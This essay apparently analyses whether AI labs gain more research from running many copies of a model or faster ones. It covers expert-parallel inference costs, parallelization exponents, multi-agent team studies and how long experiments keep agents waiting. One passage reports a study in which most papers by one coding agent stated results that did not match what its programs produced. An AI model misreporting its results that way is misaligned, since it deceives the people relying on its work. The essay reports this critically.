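Providers therefore use expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. For example, 32 chips could each hold 12 of Ling-mini-beta's 384 experts in every layer. When a router chooses experts for a token, the system sends the token's data to the chips that hold them, and those chips send back their results. Each chip reads only its own experts but applies them to tokens from the whole system's batch. The 32 chips also share one set of expert weights, which leaves enough memory for about 10,000 tokens of text per request. Rereading that text for every new token adds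 time, which having more experts does not reduce.

Expert parallelism needs much less communication than splitting every matrix among all the chips. Erdil points out that once there are more chips than active experts per token, adding more chips barely increases the amount of data sent, because each token still goes to the same number of experts. But messages between distant chips can take longer, and a chip whose experts receive unusually many tokens can delay the others.

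DeepSeek hides much of the communication time by dividing the experts into small groups. While the chips compute the results for one group, they send tokens to the next and return results from the previous one. DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general use over strong systems without this overlap, and up to 1.96 times for work such as running fast agents. Such improvements reduce the cost of running sparse models quickly, but in small batches fewer tokens still share each read of an expert's weights.

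### More capability without dearer tokens

Adding experts lets a developer improve a model without a matching rise in cost per token, if enough copies run together. A dense model's critical batch size on H100s is 303, so a batch of b requests can support up to b/303 times as many total parameters as active ones before reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. V4 Pro has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, so it would need a batch of about 9,900. The dense-model threshold is nearly the same on the newer GB200 rack, at about 313 requests based on Epoch AI's figures. With long texts, the arithmetic for attention and input processing can become the limit at much smaller batches, so storing more experts may still raise the cost per token.

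For a lab with its own chips, this makes trading copies for speed more expensive than it is with dense models. Suppose a lab runs 9,900 copies of V4 Pro in one batch. If it switches to a fifth as many copies to make each one faster, reading the weights takes about five times as long as the arithmetic, and the cost per token is about five times the minimum. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would still be at its minimum cost with that many copies, because it needs only 303. The lab can therefore keep the sparse model's extra capability at a low cost per token only if it runs many copies.

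A customer who buys tokens from a provider doesn't face this choice directly, because the provider can fill its batches with other customers' requests. Running ten copies of a very sparse model can cost that customer as little per token as running ten thousand. But the provider still has to run smaller batches for its fast tier, so sparsity may partly explain why fast tokens cost more.

Adding experts may also provide the wrong kind of capability for some research. It could help a project held up by the model's lack of knowledge, with little extra compute per token. But if the obstacle is difficult reasoning, the developer may have to add active parameters, which increases the compute needed for every token, or let the model think for longer, which uses more tokens.

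## How much research do additional copies add?

Mixture-of-experts models are cheapest to run when thousands of copies share the chips, but a lab gains from this only if it has useful work for them all. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but in research, discovering the same thing a second time is worth almost nothing. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

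Researchers can waste effort by separately testing the same idea. Avoiding this takes time, because they have to divide up the work, read each other's results and combine what they produce. Some steps also have to follow others. For example, nobody can analyze the results of a training run before it finishes, however many people are available.

### The parallelization exponent

Economists usually summarize these losses in one number, the parallelization exponent λ. If N researchers make progress at a rate proportional to N^λ, 1% more researchers raise the rate by about λ percent. Nothing is lost when λ is 1, and extra researchers add nothing when it is 0. Growth economists call the loss "stepping on toes". The exponent comes from a 1995 model by Charles Jones. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post on growth theory, credits Jones with introducing models in which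 advances also get harder to find as technology improves.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 for AI research. They also assume that half of software progress comes from thinking and half from computing power for experiments. If a lab adds copies without adding experiments, the exponent is therefore 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. This case applies to an inference budget, which doesn't cover experiments. Their simulations draw the combined exponent from a range of 0.15 to 0.6. In online debates about automated AI research, participants have used 0.4 as a pessimistic value for λ itself. At that value, having fifty times as many workers speeds up research about as much as making the original workers five times as fast.

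| Exponent | Progress with 2 times the copies | With 10 times | With 50 times | Copies needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 10 times | 50 times | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 4.0 times | 10.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 2.0 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.15 | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 102 times |

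These differences matter a lot for the choice between copies and speed. In the earlier example, $1,000 an hour bought five times as many standard copies of GPT-6.2 Astra as fast ones, while the fast copies think up to 2.5 times as fast. At the same speed, five times as many copies are worth 5 times as much if λ is 1, 2.6 times as much if λ is 0.6, and 1.9 times as much if λ is 0.4.

It is hard to estimate λ, the exponent for labor, from past growth alone. When a field hires more researchers and progress doesn't speed up in proportion, they may be duplicating each other's work, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find. In Forethought's model, historical data can be used to estimate only λ/β, where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden put this ratio at 1.2, which fits a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.25, or a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5. But if a lab suddenly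 ran ten times as many copies, it would progress twice as fast in the first case and four times as fast in the second. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgment strongly influence their results.

### A ceiling on useful copies

Even a low λ implies that a large enough group can work arbitrarily fast. If λ is 0.6, a lab could do a year's research in ten minutes with about 74 million times as many researchers. Trammell finds this implausible, and gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Engineers would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of today's engineers using today's tools could do that in ten minutes.

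He therefore adds a second input to research, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps people or AI systems divide work, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. A simulator that let the factory's engineers test many changes at once would be one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. The effective research input is then

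effective input = min(R, P)

where R is the raw research input and P is the most that current parallelization technology can use. Once R exceeds P, more copies add nothing until someone improves the technology. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. If so, historical estimates of λ come from a time when R was below P, and they can't show where the ceiling is.

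Trammell argues that a lab could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Experiments also contain steps that must run in order, so adding chips lets a lab run more experiments at once but doesn't make any one of them finish sooner.

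The ceiling matters most once AI systems do all the research, because better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Standard models predict that progress will keep accelerating if algorithms have historically improved faster than the research inputs behind them. Trammell argues that the outcome also depends on how fast P grows:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research inputs, the standard prediction holds.
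- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and his argument is mainly about when. He gives no estimate of P or its growth rate, so a lab can't use the model to decide how many copies to run. He proposes an experiment that would help, in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and the same amount of time. They would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, then measure how much that size increases with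 better coordination tools.

His underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a second approach that needs no agents. People have been competing to train NanoGPT faster, and their successive improvements are on record. A large group could have found these improvements all at once if they work independently of each other, but would have had to find them in order if each one works only on top of the last.

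*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) includes a small experiment close to the one Trammell proposes. Running four agents in parallel brought no gain on one of its four tasks, which uses nanochat, a compact open-source program for training a chatbot. It helped on the other three, and on one of them, a programming contest problem, the average best score rose by 21%. Four agents are too few to locate a ceiling on the gains from adding more, and one task could easily be unusual, but the nanochat task is the one that most resembles AI research.

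### Many independent attempts

The simplest way to use extra copies is to have each one attempt the whole task alone and keep the best result. Suppose the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is

expected best = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore raises the best score by less than the previous one did.

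*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) measured this on 12 tasks that a program can score, including speeding up code for AI chips, exploiting a known browser flaw and writing a long computer-checked proof. About 100 separate agents worked on each task for 12 hours each, all using the small open model Qwen3.8-27B. Depending on the task, the first 20 agents achieved 60–94% of the gain from all 100, and the first 50 achieved 81–100%. The formula predicts 74% for 20 agents and 90% for 50.

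Adding a copy still raised the score more than letting a single agent work longer. On a machine-learning task called Graph Node Classification, a single agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents sharing notes for 6 hours used as many agent-hours as the 12-hour run and scored 5.4 points more. Wang and colleagues varied session length only on this task.

### Small teams and large ones

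Agents can achieve more if they share what they learn. Wang and colleagues also put agents in teams of ten with a forum where members could post results and read what others had tried. The teams had no manager or assigned roles. On Graph Node Classification, a single agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. Teams beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks.

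The best use of 100 agents was usually to run ten such teams separately and keep the best team's result. This beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. The largest gain came on the computer-checked proof, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. The results for ten teams are much less certain than those for single agents because each task had only 10 or 11 teams.

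On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents, ten teams of ten scored 8–30% higher. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 also scored below the best of 100 agents working alone. Enlarging the team from 64 to 100 lowered the score every time. Members tended to copy whichever solution was ahead. In one team of ten, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but in a large team it leaves 100 agents refining the same approach. Part of the decline may instead be due to the forum's index, which listed only new and unread posts in the largest teams.

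Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, found gains from much larger teams. Their agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, had six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch so that it behaved like the original. Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. The researchers also tried 1,024 agents on one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, where the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

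The two studies' results may differ because their tasks are different in kind. A large program has thousands of features that separate agents can build in parallel, and each one adds to the total. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, only the best solution counts, so agents that pursue a slightly worse approach add nothing to the score. AI research contains both kinds of work. Building the software for an experiment probably resembles the pandoc task, while finding a better training method is closer to Wang and colleagues' tasks. The studies also used very different models, and Zhan and colleagues didn't compare their large teams with many small ones.

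The pandoc results allow a rough estimate of λ. If progress is proportional to N^λ, the time a team needs to reach a given score is proportional to 1/N^λ. A team of 8 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, a team of 32 by the 60-minute check and a team of 128 by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents took about a third of the time, which implies a λ of about 0.4. The checks are too far apart for a precise figure, and any λ above about 0.25 would fit the results.

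Using final scores instead gives a far lower exponent. From 1 to 1,024 agents, pandoc's score grew in proportion to N^0.07. But the later tests are presumably harder to pass, so this exponent combines the losses from parallel work with the rising difficulty of the task. Trammell wants experiments to avoid mixing the two. Measuring the time to reach a fixed score does this, because every team has to make the same progress.

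The same figures show that extra copies finished the work sooner but achieved less per agent-hour, which matters to a lab with a fixed budget. A single agent needed between two and six agent-hours to pass 30% of pandoc's tests, while eight agents used up to 12 agent-hours and 128 agents used up to 64.

### One agent or eight, with the same tokens

Zhan and colleagues gave each team the same number of hours, so larger teams also used far more tokens. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of teamwork from that of extra tokens in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams, where one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists. They compared the team with an ordinary single agent, with a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team, and with eight agents that worked separately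 before another copy compared their answers and chose one.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, team's tokens | Eight separate agents | Team with up to eight hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| DRACO-Internal (research using search) | 50.5% | 56.0% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
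| BrowseComp-Internal (finding obscure facts) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks (fixing software) | 27.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 23.5% |

Most of the team's advantage came from using more tokens. On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat an ordinary single agent, a single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the team's total gain. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the team scored less than a point higher than eight separate agents. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that longer sessions add little, because their agents had already been working for six hours, while most of these tasks take minutes.

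The team's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated how long each run would take if every agent wrote 50 tokens per second. The team took about a third as long as a single agent that wrote the same number of tokens, and just over half as long as eight separate agents. On mathematical proofs, it needed 48 minutes per problem, compared with 132 for the single agent. Extra copies can therefore replace serial speed on work that divides well. OpenAI charges twice as much for tokens generated up to 2.5 times as fast, while the team achieved a roughly threefold speedup without writing more tokens. Its input bill could still be higher, since every member has to read instructions and messages.

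In training, the share of the team's time spent on coordination rose from 12% with one specialist (two agents) to 30% with eight (nine agents). If every pair of agents had to keep in touch, and each link took a fraction c of both agents' time, the share for n agents would be c(n − 1). Setting c to 12% to match the two-agent team gives 96% for nine agents. If the agents communicated along a reporting tree instead, the share would be 2c(n − 1)/n, or 21% for nine. The measured 30% is much closer to the tree's figure, and the trained teams did develop a layer of lead engineers whom the others consulted.

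Coordination time alone doesn't explain the low values of λ. Nine agents that each spend 70% of their time on work other than coordination do 3.6 times as much of it as two agents that each spend 88%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.85. But lines of code grew only as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification, where there may have been less left to write. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and these exponents are probably somewhat too low because N excludes the chief executive. If output had been exactly proportional to the whole team's size, the same method would have given 0.73 rather than 1.

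Training seems to improve how well a model works in teams, which is some evidence that parallelization technology can advance. The trained model scored 3.6 points higher on average as a team than as a single agent. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA developed from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower as a team, though this may be only because it was unfamiliar with the software. Even for the trained model, larger teams weren't always better. On EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours, teams of up to two or four specialists ended slightly ahead of a single agent, and teams of up to eight ended slightly behind.

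AI companies already use far larger groups. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a group of that size can finish a very hard proof, but not how much longer 1,000 agents would have taken.

### Work that no program can score

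Keeping the best attempt requires recognizing it, which is hard for research ideas. For example, checking whether a surprising result will hold up in a larger model takes a lot of compute.

A simple extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge's ratings have a correlation of ρ with the true quality of the attempts, and both are normally distributed. Choosing the highest-rated of N attempts then gives an expected quality of

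μ + ρ × σ × a(N)

With a perfect judge, ρ is 1 and a hundred attempts gain 2.5 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.5, they gain 1.25, about as much as six attempts with a perfect judge. A lab with a judge this weak would usually gain more from a better judge than from more copies.

In Zarov and colleagues' study, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the same model chose among their answers. The separate agents did best at finding obscure facts, where a correct answer is easy to recognize once found. On professional work, they scored 3.8 points higher than a single agent, while the team scored 15.6 points higher.

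*AI-Supervisor* (2026) tests a task closer to choosing a research direction. Between one and seven agents looked for gaps in existing research on ten topics, and kept only the gaps that enough of them agreed on. The best gap's score was 4.1 with one agent and 4.0 with seven. The average score rose from 2.97 with one agent to 3.39 with three, then fell to 3.19 with seven. More agents helped filter out weak suggestions, but they didn't find better ones. In a separate comparison, pooling every agent's suggestions gave a top score of 3.67, the same as the best single agent's. The experiment is small, and a rule that requires agreement may discard unusual ideas that only one agent had.

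### Are AI copies easier to combine than people?

AI copies have some advantages over human colleagues. Trammell points out that new copies can start with identical weights and context, and share code and experiment logs, without years of education or onboarding. Zarov and colleagues' agents could read a complete record of what any teammate had done, which few human teams could manage. Forethought suggests that future systems might exchange internal states instead of writing messages, and guesses that better coordination could make large teams 3 to 10 times as capable for the same training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully when AI systems replace people, but he still expects a ceiling.

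The main disadvantage is that copies of one model tend to think alike. In the forum discussion *rebooting the singularity*, one participant objected that each human researcher brings new ideas and training, whereas each AI is an identical clone. Another comment replied that a lab duplicates a researcher to work on several questions at once, not to get a better answer to one. That is a good answer when the lab has already divided the work into separate tasks, but a weaker one when the copies also have to decide which tasks are worth doing, because they may all overlook the same possibility.

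Correlated judgment can make a large group worth very little. If N copies rate a proposal and the errors in any two ratings have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent judges. With r at 0.2, a hundred copies are worth 4.8 independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than five. The value of 0.2 is only an example, and the true figure will vary with the model and the question.

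Trammell considers the lack of variety among copies a severe limitation of today's models, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects the limitation to be temporary, since developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain and could eventually train copies to differ more than human colleagues do. A lab can already get some variety by giving copies different information, or by keeping groups apart so that they don't all imitate the same early success.

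## How much does faster thinking help when experiments take time?

Making each copy faster avoids most of these problems. A single copy that thinks ten times as fast doesn't have to coordinate with other copies, and it can use each result before deciding what to try next. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the many training runs that AI research involves.

### The research cycle

In each research cycle, the researcher decides what to test, writes the code, waits for the experiment to run, and reads the results. When the researcher is a language model, every step except the waiting consists mostly of processing and generating tokens, so higher serial speed shortens those steps.

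The waiting share, w, is the fraction of the cycle, at standard thinking speed, that faster thinking doesn't shorten. If the whole cycle takes one unit of time, waiting takes w and the other steps take 1 − w. At s times the speed, the other steps take (1 − w)/s. The cycle speedup, g, is the old length divided by the new one:

g = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a research cycle takes ten hours, of which the experiment takes five. A copy that thinks ten times as fast does its five hours of planning, coding and reading in 30 minutes. The cycle then takes 5.5 hours, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the five-hour wait, so the pace can never more than double. In general, the maximum speedup is 1/w, where w is the experiment's share of the original cycle. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to describe how much a program gains when only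 part of it gets faster.

The table gives g for several waiting shares. The speeds of 2.5 and 6 are the highest that OpenAI advertises for its Fast and Ultrafast API tiers.

| Waiting share (w) | 2.5 times the speed | 6 times | 10 times | Infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
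| 90% | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

A cycle needs the same number of tokens at any speed, so a lab pays the full premium for a fast copy on every cycle, however little time it saves. If waiting takes up 90% of a cycle, using a fast tier at twice the price would double the cost of the cycle's thinking and finish the cycle 6% faster.

### How long do AI researchers wait?

The most detailed log comes from *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 had eight chips each and 104 hours to turn a raw language model with 4 billion parameters into a useful assistant. The result scored about as well as the assistant the developer had made from the same model. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and only 3.6% reasoning. A typical agent turn lasted 4 seconds, while a full evaluation took 26 minutes and a reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours.

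Waiting took up 87% of the campaign's time, so even infinitely fast agents would have made it at most 1.15 times as fast. Faster token generation would have helped less, because the agents spent some of their working time running commands. Making only the reasoning 2.5 times as fast would have ended the campaign about 2% sooner. The agents' tokens cost $1,074 of the total of about $11,800, so doubling the token price would have raised the total by 9%.

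*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models as researchers. Each had 16 or 24 hours and eight chips to improve a 9-billion-parameter model at a given kind of task. Waiting for training and evaluation took most of the time in nearly every run with usable logs.

| What the researchers tried to improve | Time spent on training and evaluation |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76–91% |
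| Using tools in long conversations | 69–92% |
| Fixing software | 63–88% |
| Command-line work | 35–95% |

The 35% comes from a run by GPT-6 Astra in which the log doesn't account for another 36% of the time. The figures also leave out some training time, because Peng and colleagues counted any period that combined training with another activity as the other activity. On the other hand, they told the agents to keep processes in the foreground, which gave the agents less chance to do something else while a process ran.

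In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent redesigned an image-recognition model over ten weeks. The median run took about 2.5 hours and the longest about six days. If a six-day run needs five hours of thinking, even instant thinking would shorten the whole cycle by only about 3%.

Experiments that consist mainly of running a language model are an important exception. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a research agent improved a program that prompts another model to write strategies for simulated games. The agent's own work took 41% of the time, which suggests a waiting share of 59% and a ceiling of 1.7. But the other model's text generation took 86–97% of the experiment time. If a lab sped up both models, the waiting share would fall to 2–8%, and the ceiling would be at least 12.

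This may explain how Ultrafast, at up to 14 times the standard speed, could help OpenAI's researchers replace one overnight round of experiments with several in a working day. Rearranging the formula for g gives

w = (1/g − 1/s) / (1 − 1/s)

If "several" means three, then g is 3 and waiting took up at most 28% of the time at standard speed. Either the experiments consisted mostly of the model's own work, or finished results sat unread until someone came in the next morning.

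The second explanation is plausible, because people cause very long waits. *TraceLab* (2026) recorded ordinary coding sessions. The time between a person's requests made up 92% of the total, and text generation only 3%. Within a request, generation took 41% of the time and running tools took 60%, with a slight overlap. An unattended agent doesn't wait for a person, but if its work resembled these requests, generating text 2.5 times as fast would make it only about 1.3 times as fast overall.

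A short cycle can also mean that an agent skipped the experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers. Claude Code took 13.0 hours per paper, Codex 6.8 and Kimi Code 4.1. Experiments took up most of that time for all three. In 77% of the papers by Kimi Code, the fastest agent, the reported results didn't match what its programs had produced.

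### What do human researchers expect?

Human researchers also expect experiments to limit the gains from faster thinking. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra thinking would not bring an enormous speedup.

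Their estimates of how much faster a past project would have gone ranged from 1.5 times to about 10 times, and one of them thought the gain could be much larger. If the gain came only from faster thinking, 1.5 times would imply that waiting took up 66% of the project's time, and 10 times would imply 7%. If the estimates are right, the true shares must be higher, because the scenario also included 30 times as many workers, who could choose and design experiments better.

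The researchers also estimated the gains from four such improvements. The first three columns show how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, and the last shows how much faster the whole project would go.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
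| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs | about the same as from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | very large | little |
| 5 | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.05 times |

Five people chosen through the interviewer's professional contacts are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Their disagreement is still informative, since researchers 3 and 5 evidently have very different ideas of how wasteful today's experiments are.

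### Can a fast thinker avoid the wait?

The formula for g assumes that a fast copy runs the same experiments as a slow one and does nothing while they run. A forum post, *Agent level parallelism*, disputes this using the example of an emulated human brain that runs 1,000 times as fast as a biological one. The emulation could refine its theory or plan the next experiment during a run. The system could also switch to another agent with something useful to think about, or use the idle agent's hardware for the experiment. Many interesting experiments are also probably short.

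Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that abundant thinking would let a lab run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early and optimize all the software involved.

| Response | Calendar time for each result | Experiment compute for each result |
|---|---|---|
| Work on another project during the run | No saving | No saving |
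| Plan the next experiment during the run | Saves time | No saving |
| Spread the run over more chips | Saves time | No saving, and often a slight increase |
| Run a smaller experiment | Saves time | Saves compute |
| Stop an unpromising run early | Saves time | Saves compute |
| Write faster experiment code | Saves time | Saves compute |
| Choose experiments better, so that fewer are necessary | Saves time | Saves compute |

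**Working on other projects** during experiments lets each copy get more done, but no single project finishes sooner. In the ten-hour example, a copy at ten times the speed needs half an hour of thinking per cycle, so it could keep about 11 projects going at once. A lab that pays by the token, unlike an employer paying a salary, pays nothing while a copy waits, so it has less reason to keep the copy busy. If it has 11 separate projects, it can assign them to standard copies at a lower price per token.

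**Planning during the run** saves time but can make extra speed less valuable. If a standard copy could do all its thinking for the next cycle while the current experiment runs, the ten-hour cycle would shrink to five hours. A faster copy would finish its plan earlier but still wait for the same experiment. In practice, some of the thinking has to come after the result, and extra speed shortens that part. The result can also make advance plans useless.

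Faster thinking is particularly helpful for small experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed said coding time usually limits these experiments. If an experiment needs five hours of thinking and coding but runs for only 20 minutes, waiting takes up about 6% of the cycle, and doing the thinking and coding ten times as fast makes the whole cycle 6.4 times as fast. A fast copy therefore has more reason than a slow one to choose many small experiments over one large one. The main difficulty is that small-scale results can mislead. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

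**Stopping early and writing faster code** shorten the run itself. If they make it e times as fast, the speedup becomes

g = 1 / (w/e + (1 − w)/s)

If half the cycle is spent waiting for experiments and thinking is ten times faster, halving the experiments' running time raises g from 1.8 to 3.3. Zhou and colleagues found some room to shorten running times. Jobs held their chips for 93% of the available hours, but the chips were computing for only about 75%, partly because each step of reinforcement learning had to wait for the longest answer in its batch. Closing the whole gap would have provided 24% more computation from the same hardware.

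The best use of extra speed may be to make better choices. In the ten-hour example, a copy at ten times the speed could spend 2.5 hours on thinking and coding instead of half an hour. It would do five times as much thinking as a standard copy, and the cycle would take 7.5 hours instead of 5.5. The extra thinking would save calendar time if it cut the number of cycles by more than 27%.

Extra thinking multiplies the token bill, but this may matter little when experiments cost much more than tokens. Doubling the thinking in Zhou and colleagues' campaign would have paid for itself if it had saved 10% of the chip time. Standard copies can also think for longer, but this delays the next run more than the same amount of thinking by a fast copy.

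### Why copies and speed compete differently for chips

Additional copies need chips for their experiments, and an inference budget doesn't include those chips. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run one experiment at a time. Each experiment takes five hours, and a standard copy needs another five hours to read the result and prepare the next experiment.

| Researchers | Experiments per day | Share of time the chips are busy |
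|---|---|---|
| One standard copy | 2.4 | 50% |
| Two standard copies | 4.8 | 100% |
| Ten standard copies | 4.8 | 100% |
| One copy at 10 times the speed | 4.4 | 91% |

The second copy doubles the number of experiments by using the chips while the first one thinks. The next eight add no experiments because the chips are already in constant use. With ten copies, each can use the chips only once every 50 hours, and results from the other nine may make its plan obsolete before its turn comes. The lab could divide the chips among the ten copies instead, but each experiment would then have to be a tenth of the size or take about ten times as long.

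The single fast copy runs slightly fewer experiments than two standard copies, but it sees every earlier result before planning the next experiment. When two copies take turns, each has to prepare its experiment while the other's is still running. Speed therefore helps more than an extra copy when each experiment depends heavily on the one before, and less when the experiments are independent.

In general, if a lab can run K experiments at once, the largest number of copies that can work without queuing is

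K × (1 + (1 − w) / (w × s))

In the example this falls from 2 at standard speed to 1.1 at ten times the speed, so the lab can use fewer copies when they are faster. Once the chips are always busy, extra speed doesn't increase the number of experiments, because it shortens only the gaps between runs.

In Zhou and colleagues' campaign, each agent kept several experiments going at once, and chips spent less than 1% of their time idle while waiting for their agents. Faster agents could have made better-informed choices, but they could hardly have run more experiments of the same size. Safdar and Saadeldin deliberately ran one experiment at a time, accepting a longer project, because changing several things in parallel makes it harder to tell what caused a result.

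AI companies may leave larger gaps in chip use than this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, say that companies use chips less fully in research than in final training runs, partly because of waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. They estimate that final runs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. So most of the spending went on work where such gaps are common, but Denain and Wu don't estimate how long the chips sit idle.

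### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs uses about σ percent more compute per researcher. A lab can largely replace one input with the other when σ is above 1, but if σ is 0 it needs them in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing.

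Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first treated raw computing power as the input and estimated σ at 2.58. When they instead used the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

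The estimates diverge because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. But if that money is treated as spending on large experiments, companies spent more even as each experiment became more expensive, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without the experiments.

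If labor and experiments have equal weight, ten times the labor with the same experiment compute produces 4.6 times the research effort under the first estimate, before any losses from parallel work, and no increase under the second. For a lab with a fixed inference budget, the first estimate favors getting the most thinking from that budget, which usually means running standard copies. The second implies that adding copies or speed stops helping once the lab has enough to keep its experiments running. Up to that point, a few faster copies could do the thinking needed between runs.

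Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the choice. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate if the true ratio changed over time. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, which would make labor and compute mild complements.

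Forethought doubts that experiments near the size of the largest models are essential. The number of such experiments that the world's chips could run has fallen over the past decade, so algorithmic progress should have slowed if they were the bottleneck. Forethought's preferred range corresponds to a σ between about 0.83 and 1, which means ten times the labor would produce roughly three times the research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats experiment compute as a possible bottleneck.

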